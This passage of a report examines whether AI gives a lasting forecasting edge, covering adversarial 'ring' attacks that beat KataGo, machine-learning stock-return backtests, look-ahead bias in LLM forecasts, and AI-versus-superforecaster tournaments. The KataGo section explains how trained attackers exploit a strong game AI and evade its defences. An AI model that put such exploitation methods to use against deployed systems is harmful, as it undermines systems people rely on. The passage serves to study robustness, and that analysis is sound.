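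The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. The researchers then repeated the training against the protected version and got a different attack. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

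The ring attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attack won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker was bad at Go in general and lost even to amateurs.

Humans could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players later used the ring attack against several other leading programs.

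KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding ring positions to its training. The original attack almost stopped working, but a retrained attacker won 47 percent of its games against the improved network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other was a new program built around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the weakness. New attackers beat all three defences in a large share of games.

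| Defence | Successful attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
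| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates aren't directly comparable, because defenders that examine more positions are harder to beat. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, one attacker's success against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 percent when KataGo examined sixteen times as many positions. Another attacker won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round defence at 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defences therefore made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack is easy to stop, but that an attacker who can keep training against the latest version finds another. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a defender would need a lot of compute to discover every weakness in advance. The newest network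 tested dates from May 2024, and KataGo has continued training since, so these tests don't measure the current program.

Newer experiments have found the same weakness in other games. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker eventually won more than half its games against the best program from every training method in the comparison. Training against a varied population of opponents made most programs harder to exploit but did not protect them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers trained that opponent only once per defence, so the exact gap is uncertain.

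In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He had studied the program for months. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin lost the first game after KataGo played an unusual second move, which he thought might have lost it about one point but which made a month of his preparation useless. He won the next two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) says he concentrated on territory in the last game and avoided aggressive fighting. He had noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which is useful to know when starting ahead. He appears to have played ordinary Go, so the match doesn't show whether the ring attack still works. Shin was not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with the same head start.

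### When an edge survives

These responses work only if rivals notice the advantage or its effects, have time to react, and can obtain what they lack or change what they do. The advantage can last if one of these conditions fails.

A forecast is easiest to keep secret when nobody can connect it with the actions based on it. A fund that places small orders among thousands of others reveals less than one whose orders move the price, but it also earns less. Users of a widely sold AI model start with little secrecy, because a rival can buy the same model and test it in private. Even a closed model gives incomplete protection, because an attack developed against one model can work against another. The original ring attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 percent of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who could adapt as he played, also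 beat Leela Zero.

A temporary advantage can still be valuable if it is used quickly. In the stylised market, a firm that has no competitors for one year makes $90 million in that time. If rivals can copy a system within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect of states, the advantage is briefer. But a surprise attack may need to work only once. If it destroys the other side's air force, copying the attacker's system three months later may be too late.

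Exclusive data are harder to copy than a model. A shipping company's cargo records might help it forecast trade figures, and a rival with a better model but no such records could not easily match its forecasts. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that everyone can buy the same information at the same cost, so their result that informed traders gain nothing after costs doesn't apply to such a company, though its trades would still reveal part of what it knew.

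Some opponents can't adapt. The frozen copy of KataGo kept losing to the ring attack because losing one game didn't change how it played the next. A wheat harvest doesn't react to a forecast either, although wheat traders do. Many organisations can adapt, but slowly. An army may know that its routines are predictable and still need years to change them.

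## Tests on past data: stock returns and economic forecasts

Past share prices can't react to a forecast, so a backtest shows what a method would have earned if no rival had responded to it. This is an easy way to check whether the method had any advantage at all, but we can learn little from it about how long an advantage lasts.

### How a return-prediction study works

Researchers start with a table with one row for each company in each month, as in the earlier example. The last column gives the return on the company's shares over the following month, minus the interest on a safe investment. The researchers fit a model to the early years, called the training window, and use some later years to choose its settings. Then they run it on a test window, which contains data they didn't use in either step. Many refit the model every year, so a forecast for 1995 uses only data up to 1994.

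To trade on the forecasts, researchers rank all the companies by forecast each month, buy shares in the top 10% and sell short those in the bottom 10%. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. This long-short portfolio gains when the shares bought do better than the shares sold short, whether or not the market rises. Researchers usually judge it by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility, the typical size of the swings around that average.

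They judge the forecasts themselves with a version of the R² that Martin and colleagues used for Twitter. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define it as

out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ(r − forecast)² / Σ(r − past average)²

Here r is the actual return, and both the forecast and the past average use only earlier data. A model that does worse than the past average gets a negative score.

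Goyal and Welch had found that the past average return almost always gave better forecasts of the American stock market than regressions on dividends, interest rates and similar variables. Campbell and Thompson repeated the test on monthly data, with forecasts starting in 1927, and only two of their four measures of how expensive shares were had a positive R². One reason was that the regressions had too little data. In the early 1930s shares were very cheap compared with company earnings, which should have pointed to high returns. But the short record available at the time gave the relationship the wrong sign, so the regression predicted that shares would do worse than safe investments. Campbell and Thompson then used economic theory to make up for the missing data, ignoring any relationship with the wrong sign and replacing negative forecasts with zero. This never made the results worse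 and almost always improved them.

### Nine hundred predictors

Most later work with machine learning starts from *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, a 2020 study by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu. They forecast the monthly stock returns of individual American companies, training and tuning their models on data from 1957 to 1986 and testing them on the following 30 years. For individual companies, they used zero in the R² formula instead of the company's past average return, which is so noisy that it is too easy to beat.

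*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, reports that an ordinary linear model with more than 900 predictors had an R² below zero. With that many predictors, some will match past returns by luck, and the model gives them weight. Penalising large weights, or merging the predictors into a few combined ones, raised the R² to about 0.26 percent. Neural networks and decision trees reached between 0.33 and 0.40 percent. They can also use interactions between predictors, such as a variable that matters only for small companies.

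An R² of 0.4 percent means that 99.6 percent of the variation remains unexplained. It can still be worth a lot to an investor. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio from always holding an asset. If the investor instead holds more of it when the forecast is high, in proportion to the forecast, Campbell and Thompson's analysis leads to a new Sharpe ratio S*:

S*² = (S² + R²) / (1 − R²)

The numerator is the average squared forecast, including both the asset's usual return and the part that varies from month to month. The denominator is the risk that remains after the forecast. Both are in units of the asset's variance. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.52 is 0.15 a month, so S² is 0.0225. Adding an R² of 0.004 and dividing by 0.996 gives a squared monthly ratio of 0.0266, which is an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.57.

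That is a modest gain from timing one asset, but such gains add up across many assets. Suppose an investor has forecasts of the same quality for 100 assets that move independently and earn nothing on average. Each adds about 0.004 to the squared monthly Sharpe ratio, and together they give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2. Real shares tend to rise and fall together, so the true gain is much smaller. Timing the S&P 500 index with the neural networks of Gu and colleagues gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 from holding the index. Their long-short portfolio of individual companies' shares had a ratio of 1.35, more than double that of a leading regression-based strategy.

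### What remains after costs

These are paper returns, before trading costs. Suppose a long-short portfolio earns 1 percent a month and replaces 80 percent of its holdings each month. It must close old positions and open new ones on both sides, so its monthly trades add up to 3.2 times the amount invested on one side. If each trade costs 0.2 percent of its value, costs total 0.64 percent a month, leaving a return of 0.36 percent. Trading costs are highest for tiny companies, whose shares trade rarely. These companies' prices are also the most likely to be wrong.

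Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker found in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023) that deep-learning strategies earned much of their profit from shares that are hard to trade and in periods when trading is difficult. Profits fell considerably when the researchers left out very small companies, companies in financial distress or months of high volatility, and reasonable trading costs reduced profits further. Some of the advantage survived. The signals still worked in recent years, and for shares the strategies bought as well as those they sold short, which matters because short selling is expensive and sometimes impossible.

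The choice of predictors also inflates the backtest results. Many of the 900 columns exist because a researcher noticed that a quantity, such as a company's recent growth in assets, was correlated with past returns. A backtest that begins in 1987 may therefore use a pattern that nobody published until 2005. Although the model is trained only on earlier data, the people who chose its inputs already knew the later returns. Campbell and Thompson mention a related worry among economists, that researchers try many variables and report only those that appear to work.

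### More parameters than data

Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued more boldly in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024) that forecasters should prefer models with many more parameters, the values that training adjusts, than observations. In their main example, they generated up to 12,000 random transformations of 15 familiar economic variables and trained the model on just twelve months of data to forecast the next month's return on the American stock market. They reported that performance improved as the model grew, as long as a penalty kept the parameters small. A traditional statistician would instead expect such a model to fit the twelve months perfectly and learn nothing useful for forecasting.

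Stefan Nagel worked out what such a model does in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025). When the parameters vastly outnumber the months, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the returns in the training window:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

The model weights each month by how closely its economic conditions resemble today's. Conditions change slowly within a year, so the most similar months are mainly the most recent ones. The model therefore forecasts a high return when recent returns have been high, an old trading rule called momentum, and it bets less when conditions are unstable. Nagel also ran the model on artificial data in which high returns tended to come before low ones. It still bet on momentum and did badly.

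Kelly and Malamud have defended their result. It isn't a flaw that the forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes, since every linear regression produces one. The results on artificial data are a stronger objection, because a model that had learned from its twelve months of data would have changed its bets when the pattern reversed. It seems more likely that the model's design made it follow momentum, which happened to work well in the history of the American market. Nagel's objection concerns very short training windows, so it doesn't apply to Gu and colleagues, whose models learned from decades of data on thousands of companies.

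### Language models that read headlines

Tables of accounts and prices leave out most of what investors read. In 2023 Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang had ChatGPT label news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price, using only headlines from after the model's training text ended. They scored the labels as +1, −1 and 0 and found that the scores predicted the next day's returns.

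This design is sound, but the test period is short. A model whose training text ends in December 2023 has at most one year of clean results by December 2024. By then its developer will probably have released a better model trained on newer text, and the clean period for that model starts later. The most capable models therefore have the shortest clean records, and researchers who want more data are tempted to test on earlier years.

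On 28 July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for Covid drugs. The next day its shares rose by as much as 318 percent. Journalists wrote about this for months, and later language models were almost certainly trained on their articles. Suppose a researcher shows the original headline to a model trained on text up to 2023 and asks whether the news is good for the shares. If the model answers "good", this counts as a correct forecast in the backtest, but the researcher can't tell from the answer whether the model inferred that the loan would help Kodak or reproduced a link between the loan and the price rise from its training text.

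Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found a way to separate memory from reasoning. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. The model had no news to reason about, so any confident answer had to come from memory. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, it gave "up" a probability of 99.99 percent.

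They then measured whether the headline labels predicted returns better when this memory was stronger, using 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. A label one step better, such as good instead of neutral, was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day. When this memory was one standard deviation stronger, the effect grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. The memory query also predicted returns by itself. Although the model was shown no news, an answer of "up" with full certainty was associated with a return 0.26 points higher than an answer of "unknown".

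Gao and colleagues describe the problem with a simple equation:

forecast = best honest forecast + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted at the time. L is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and γ is how much it uses this memory when it forecasts. Both lie between 0 and 1. The expected squared error is (1 − γL)² times the irreducible error. If γ is 0.5 and L is 0.8, the model's error is only 36 percent of what should have been the minimum. Look-ahead bias can therefore make a forecaster seem to exceed the limit that the argument about a human ceiling depends on.

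The test shows that memory contributes to the results but not how much. Its strongest evidence is that recall falls to near zero exactly where the training text ends. For 2024, the model's combined confidence in "up" and "down" never exceeded 0.01 percent in 7,806 queries. Gao and colleagues also report that the link between recall and accuracy disappears in 2024, but this adds little, because such a link can hardly show up when recall is always near zero. Some of the link in earlier years may also have a cause other than memory. Events like the Kodak loan are easy to remember and are followed by unusually large price moves, so a model that read the headline well would earn more on those days even if it didn't remember the result.

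The same test gave a weaker result for forecasts of company investment. The model used the opening of each of 106,994 transcripts of company earnings calls to predict how much the company would invest two quarters later. Each standard deviation increase in recall raised the signal's accuracy by about 12 percent. Newspapers report far less about a company's quarterly investment than about its share price, so the model had less to memorise. Recall was above one half in only 2.1 percent of cases.

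### Models with a fixed date

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before the period it has to predict. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages that a crawler had collected by that year. They also had to train the models on examples of following instructions. Developers often generate such examples with a modern AI, which could include later knowledge, so Yan and colleagues allowed the examples to contain only words from a document of the right date, plus connecting words such as conjunctions. As a check, they measured how well a model trained on text up to 2020 predicted the wording of news headlines, and found that its predictions grew steadily worse for headlines after that year.

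They then compared two ways of labelling 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean version, each year's model labelled only the next year's headlines. In the leaky version, the 2024 model labelled them all. Each day an imaginary portfolio bought shares in companies with good news and sold short those with bad news. They repeated the comparison with PIT, a larger family of dated models from another team. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

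| Model | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, leaky | Share of the leaky ratio that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 | 12% |
| DatedGPT, basic version | 0.78 | 1.27 | 39% |
| PIT, basic version | 3.37 | 3.52 | 4% |
| PIT, trained to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 | 41% |

The two strongest models keep most of their performance without leakage. For the best DatedGPT model, the return associated with a typical change in the label falls from 0.33 to 0.28 percentage points, a loss of 14 percent. A third family, ChronoGPT, performed poorly and showed no significant effect of leakage on returns.

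When the clean and leaky models disagreed about a headline, the leaky model's difference helped predict returns. Yan and colleagues found that one standard deviation of disagreement was associated with 0.264 percentage points of return the next day, which they attribute to knowledge of the future. Part of this could instead come from the 2024 model being slightly better at reading, since it averaged 41.8 on general language tests and the 2013 model averaged 39.4. Yan and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the gap, because every model trained on about the same amount of text and PIT's clean results were stable after 2014. These models are tiny by current standards. A much larger model can memorise more, so its backtests may contain more leakage than the table suggests.

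A Sharpe ratio of 3.20 is exceptionally high, but it doesn't include trading costs. The portfolio earned 0.73 percent a day before those costs. If it replaced all its holdings daily, it would trade four times the amount invested on one side, so a cost of 0.18 percent per trade would eliminate the profit. The amount that could be invested this way was also limited, because there were only about 22 headlines per trading day and the portfolio held equal amounts of large and small companies. The result is good evidence that a small model can read financial news sensibly, but much weaker evidence that a fund could have earned these returns.

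Researchers can't easily repeat this experiment with the best models. Merchant and Levy (2025) point out in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* that training one for a backtest is too expensive, and that developers collected much of the necessary text only recently. There may not be enough text from before 2010 to train a "2010" version of a leading model, however much a developer spent. Simpler precautions don't work well either. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models still recalled past values when researchers hid names or told the models to ignore later events.

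Merchant and Levy instead correct a large model's answers as it writes. They train one small model on the material to be kept and another on the material to be forgotten. At each word, the large model has a score for every possible next word, and they adjust it as follows:

new score = large model's score + α × (keeping model's score − forgetting model's score)

If only the forgetting model gives a word a high probability, the word probably reflects later knowledge, so the method lowers its score. In one test, the method made a model asked to suggest takeover targets much less likely to name companies whose takeovers it had memorised. But if the small models format lists differently from the large one, the correction can be applied to the wrong word. Even a good result can't prove that the model has forgotten everything relevant, because nobody has a true 2010 version to compare it with.

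### Inflation and interest rates

Researchers have much less data for forecasting a whole economy than for forecasting thousands of companies. In *AI can't even forecast inflation*, the newsletter writer Klement describes how an economist at the San Francisco branch of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, and her colleagues compared ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation with those of a public statistical model from the Cleveland branch. Up to April 2023, ChatGPT's error was more than twice as large as the model's. It was more than twelve times as large over the next year, and more than seven times as large from May 2024, when the outcomes were certainly not in ChatGPT's training text.

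ChatGPT did badly even for months it had probably read about, so look-ahead bias doesn't guarantee a good backtest. A model may have learned the general story of the 2021 inflation without using the exact monthly figures. The large ratios need care because inflation after May 2024 was so easy to forecast that the Cleveland model's error was tiny, and seven times a tiny error may still be modest. The Cleveland model also has the advantage of estimating inflation for the current period from existing figures, such as oil and petrol prices. Klement's conclusion that ChatGPT is "absolutely useless for economics" is too strong for a test of older models against a specialised tool, but the test does show that general knowledge is a poor substitute for the right data.

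Interest-rate decisions are a better test of judgment, because a committee announces a clear decision on a known date. They also have very strong benchmarks. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study that found that prices on the prediction market Kalshi did better than professional forecasters. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a Financial Times analysis in which the firm's human superforecasters were on average 30 percent more accurate in 2024 and 2025 than the futures market, where traders bet on future interest rates.

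In 2026 the Financial Times added an AI system to this comparison in the backtest mentioned earlier, which began with the November 2024 decision. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result, reports that the AI did as well as the market but no better. The system's explanations suggest that this was because it based its forecasts on the market's. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it had started from Polymarket and FedWatch, a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities. The Financial Times concluded that the system couldn't yet tell where the market was wrong.

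Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a probability of 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dropped below 90 for a time. The Federal Reserve cut rates, so the superforecasters scored slightly better than the market. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, 100 percent scores 0, 92 percent scores 0.0064 and 88 percent scores 0.0144. If the Federal Reserve had held rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85. Making up that difference would take 24 successes like the September one, or three years of decisions at eight scheduled meetings a year. The AI test covered only about thirteen meetings, too few to tell a forecaster with better judgment from one who is slightly overconfident and hasn't yet been surprised.

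Good Judgment gives a second example, which makes it harder to attribute the superforecasters' success to luck alone. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Fed had not signalled that it would stop, and they were right. An AI that starts from market prices would presumably have moved with them. This limit comes from how developers built the system, not from what a language model can do. They could hide the prices from it, but it would then lose the best single source of information available.

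### One history

Economists can't rerun history to get more data, and the records they have are short and uneven. Campbell and Thompson had American share prices from 1871, but good monthly data on total returns begin only in 1927. Many other series begin shortly after the First World War, and figures for the book value of companies start in 1926. Adding more companies adds many rows of data but less new information, because one event can affect many companies at once. Thousands of share prices fell together in March 2020, but a model trained on all of them still has data from only one pandemic. The United States has had twelve recessions since 1948, and several had causes that didn't recur.

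The patterns in the data also change over time. Interest rates behaved very differently after 1951, when the Federal Reserve stopped holding them down for the Treasury, so older data can mislead a model about newer decades. In the late 1990s, shares became more expensive than ever before, and models based on share valuations predicted extremely low returns. The market kept rising for years before the low returns came in the early 2000s, too late to help an investor whose clients had already left.

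Revisions to official statistics create look-ahead bias even in models that aren't trained on text. A statistical office may report that the economy grew by 1 percent, then two years later revise this to a fall of 0.5 percent. A current database usually contains only the revised figure, so a recession model tested on it will seem to have given an early warning, even though the figure available on the day of the forecast showed growth. To avoid this, researchers need copies of the data as they stood at each date, but these don't exist for many countries and older periods.

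Governments and funds would most like to test a language model on crises, but those are also the periods it recalls best. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Llama's average recall of share-price movements peaked in 2020 at 0.88, where 1 means complete confidence. Its recall of company investment peaked in 2020 and in 2008, the year of the financial crisis. Leaving out the best-recalled cases would therefore remove most of the crises along with much of the bias.

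Good methods, like bad ones, are hard to recognise from a short record. As a rough rule, multiplying an annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years gives the number of standard errors by which a result differs from zero, and researchers usually ask for two before treating the result as more than luck. A daily strategy with a ratio of 3.2 reaches that threshold in about five months. An investor who uses an R² of 0.4 percent to time the whole market, raising the Sharpe ratio from 0.52 to 0.57, gains about as much as from a separate strategy with a ratio of 0.22. That gain would take about 80 years to reach the threshold. Even if the forecasts were as good as claimed, the timing would have about a one in four chance of doing worse than holding the market over any ten years. In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their study, Campbell and Thompson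 also concluded that a variable that truly predicts returns is quite likely to go through a long period in which it appears not to.

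## Tests on future events: forecasting tournaments

Asking about future events avoids look-ahead bias because the outcomes can't be in a model's training text, so researchers don't have to work out what that text contained. The system can also search the web freely, whereas a search in a backtest may turn up an article published after the event. Metaculus (2026) adds that developers can't train a system directly on the answers, since nobody has them yet.

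### How a system makes one forecast

One Metaculus question from early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a stock-market listing before 15 March. If a scaffold like Cassi's received this question on 1 February, a language model would first split it into smaller questions: whether OpenAI has hired banks, how long companies usually take to file after hiring them, and whether a confidential filing counts under the question's rules.

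The scaffold turns these into web searches, discards old or irrelevant results, such as a rumour from two years earlier, and gives the rest to several models. Metaculus, for example, instructs its own, simpler bots at this stage. Before stating a probability, each bot has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also reminds the bots that the world usually changes slowly.

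Suppose five models answer 3, 4, 6, 7 and 30 percent. The average is 10 percent and the median is 6. Using the median reduces the error if the fifth model mistook a rumour for an announcement, but discards the best forecast if that model was the only one to notice a real announcement. In Cassi's scaffold, a further model reads the reasoning behind all five answers before giving the final number, so it has a chance to distinguish these cases.

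### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute uses two kinds of question in ForecastBench. Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with public data, including share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of armed conflict. The market questions come from four forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

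In May 2026, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions, which are about data series. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Institute considers the July result more significant than the May one because, like Good Judgment, it thinks AI may have an advantage on dataset questions.

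On both kinds of question combined, the Institute found several systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. It tested each system by assuming that it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, then calculating how often luck alone would produce a result at least as bad for the system as the one observed. That probability was 41 percent for Cassi, 15 and 16 percent for two entries from xAI, and 14 percent for one from Google DeepMind. Statisticians usually want less than 5 percent before they conclude that there is a real difference. These results don't establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a small enough test would fail to distinguish almost any two forecasters. The Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

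The Institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so none of them answered the questions on which the 2026 systems were scored. It compares the two groups by statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time. As a simplified example, suppose an old model was 0.03 Brier points worse than superforecasters in 2024, and a new system is 0.03 points better than that model in 2026. The new system then appears to equal the superforecasters. But the old model's knowledge is now two years out of date, so it may forecast worse than it used to. If its score has worsened by 0.01 points, the new system is 0.01 points behind the superforecasters.

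The Institute planned a fresh round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove the need for this step.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in, and in randomised experiments teams have done better than individuals. A new round with the same design would give the Institute a newer human baseline but may still underestimate what superforecasters can do.

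Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can answer from climate data. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data to look up. It hasn't found language models equal to its superforecasters on such questions, though it admits that the sample is small.

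AI systems may also be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices, which left little room to improve on them. If its forecasts varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, they typically differed by only about 3 points from what the price alone would imply. Even if all those differences were well judged, they would have improved its Brier score by only about 0.001. However, this finding concerns an older model and doesn't show that Cassi's system does the same. Researchers could check by adding an imaginary contestant that always submits the market price and seeing whether the leading systems beat it.

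Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest that has regular updates, questions from real decision-makers and a range of time horizons, and that displays everyone's forecasts publicly. Most of these changes would be improvements, but displaying the forecasts would bring back the copying problem, because an AI could read the superforecasters' numbers before submitting its own.

### Bots against professionals

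Metaculus's tournaments address several of these objections. Its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots during the same season, so comparing them doesn't require extrapolating from an old baseline. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hides from the bots.

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions. Choosing them by their results on the shared 99 would have included some bots that were just lucky on those questions, making the team look better than it was. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

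Metaculus compares the teams with this score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Suppose the bots give the OpenAI filing a 6 percent chance and the professionals give it 3 percent. If OpenAI doesn't file, the bots score 100 × ln(0.94/0.97), or about −3. If it does, they score 100 × ln(0.06/0.03), or about +69. A team can therefore lose on most questions and still tie overall by scoring well on a few surprising outcomes. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

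| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Ben Wilson, a research engineer at Metaculus, reports the summer score and a 93.5 percent probability of a gap at least that large between equally good teams (Wilson 2026). The summer interval in the table is calculated from that probability. The earlier season's score of −20.03 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, as a geometric average. The summer score of −1.25 means they gave it about 1 percent less. If the professionals gave the right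 answer 60 percent, the bots would have given it about 49 percent in the earlier season and 59 percent in the summer.

Bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and early 2026. There is much less evidence about the trend before and after. After the 2025 tournaments, Metaculus saw no clear trend, and the change from spring to summer 2026 is far too small to distinguish from luck. Good Judgment cites these tournaments as showing that professionals lead "by a large margin", which fairly describes most earlier seasons but not the two in 2026.

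The professionals still did better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Metaculus warns against reading much into individual rankings, because the more competitors there are, the more likely someone is to rank too high or too low by luck.

Some details of the contest favour the bots. The professionals have three days to answer a question and the bots answer in the last hour and a half, so the bots can use news that a professional who answered early may have missed. Metaculus's software also rejects the worst numerical forecasts, which saves a malfunctioning bot from an enormous penalty. Some developers have exploited questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which people can't easily do by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus notices such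 questions, it now converts them to a format that removes the advantage.

In spring, the bots were 3.5 points ahead of the professionals on numerical questions and 2.5 points behind on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus cautions that the samples are small. If the pattern held, it would suggest that AI does better at extending a data series than at judging whether an event will happen.

This is the closest contest so far to the one that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction requires, with trained people working as a team over more than one season. The professionals may have had better tools than the prediction allows for, since leading human forecasters already use AI for research. The bots have matched the professionals but not clearly beaten them. However, the questions range from petrol prices to sport, so the overall score can't settle a claim about geopolitics. The questions are also all short-term,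 which Good Judgment says limits the conclusions anyone can draw.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to both people and AI. Hindustan Times reported that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. In the previous Cup, humans took the top two places and Preseen's system came third.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such results as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. He nevertheless concludes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI is now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had argued that it was not.

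A Cup has hundreds of entrants and, according to Astral Codex Ten, only about fifty questions. With so many competitors, the winner is usually both good and lucky. A ranking gives only the order of the forecasters, while a paired comparison measures the gap between two forecasters on the same questions and the uncertainty of that gap. In the same season that an AI won the Cup, Metaculus made a paired comparison between the teams of professionals and top bots in its summer tournament and found almost no gap between them.

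Rankings can also reward reckless forecasts. Suppose five questions all depend on whether a war breaks out, and the true chance of war is 20 percent. An honest forecaster answers 20 percent to each, and a gambler answers 60. The gambler's Brier score is 0.32 worse on each question if there is no war and 0.48 better if there is. The gambler does worse on average but has a one-in-five chance of jumping ahead of every honest forecaster. Among hundreds of entrants, a few will probably take such a risk, deliberately or through overconfidence, and one of them may win.

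The results also depend on who enters. The human competitors aren't necessarily the best in the world, and some may have little time for the contest. Entrants earn the most points by staying close to the right answer for longest, so a bot that rereads the news every hour has an advantage over a person who must fit forecasting around a job. Frequent updating is useful in practice, but it can raise a bot's score even if the bot judges the same facts no better than a person would.

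### How many questions a fair test needs

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a new system is really better than its analysts. Both answer the same questions, and the ministry calculates the difference between their Brier scores on each one. The number of independent questions it needs is

questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences / average difference)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5 percent. The value 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. If the true difference is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the ministry needs about 785 questions. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions, about 3,140.

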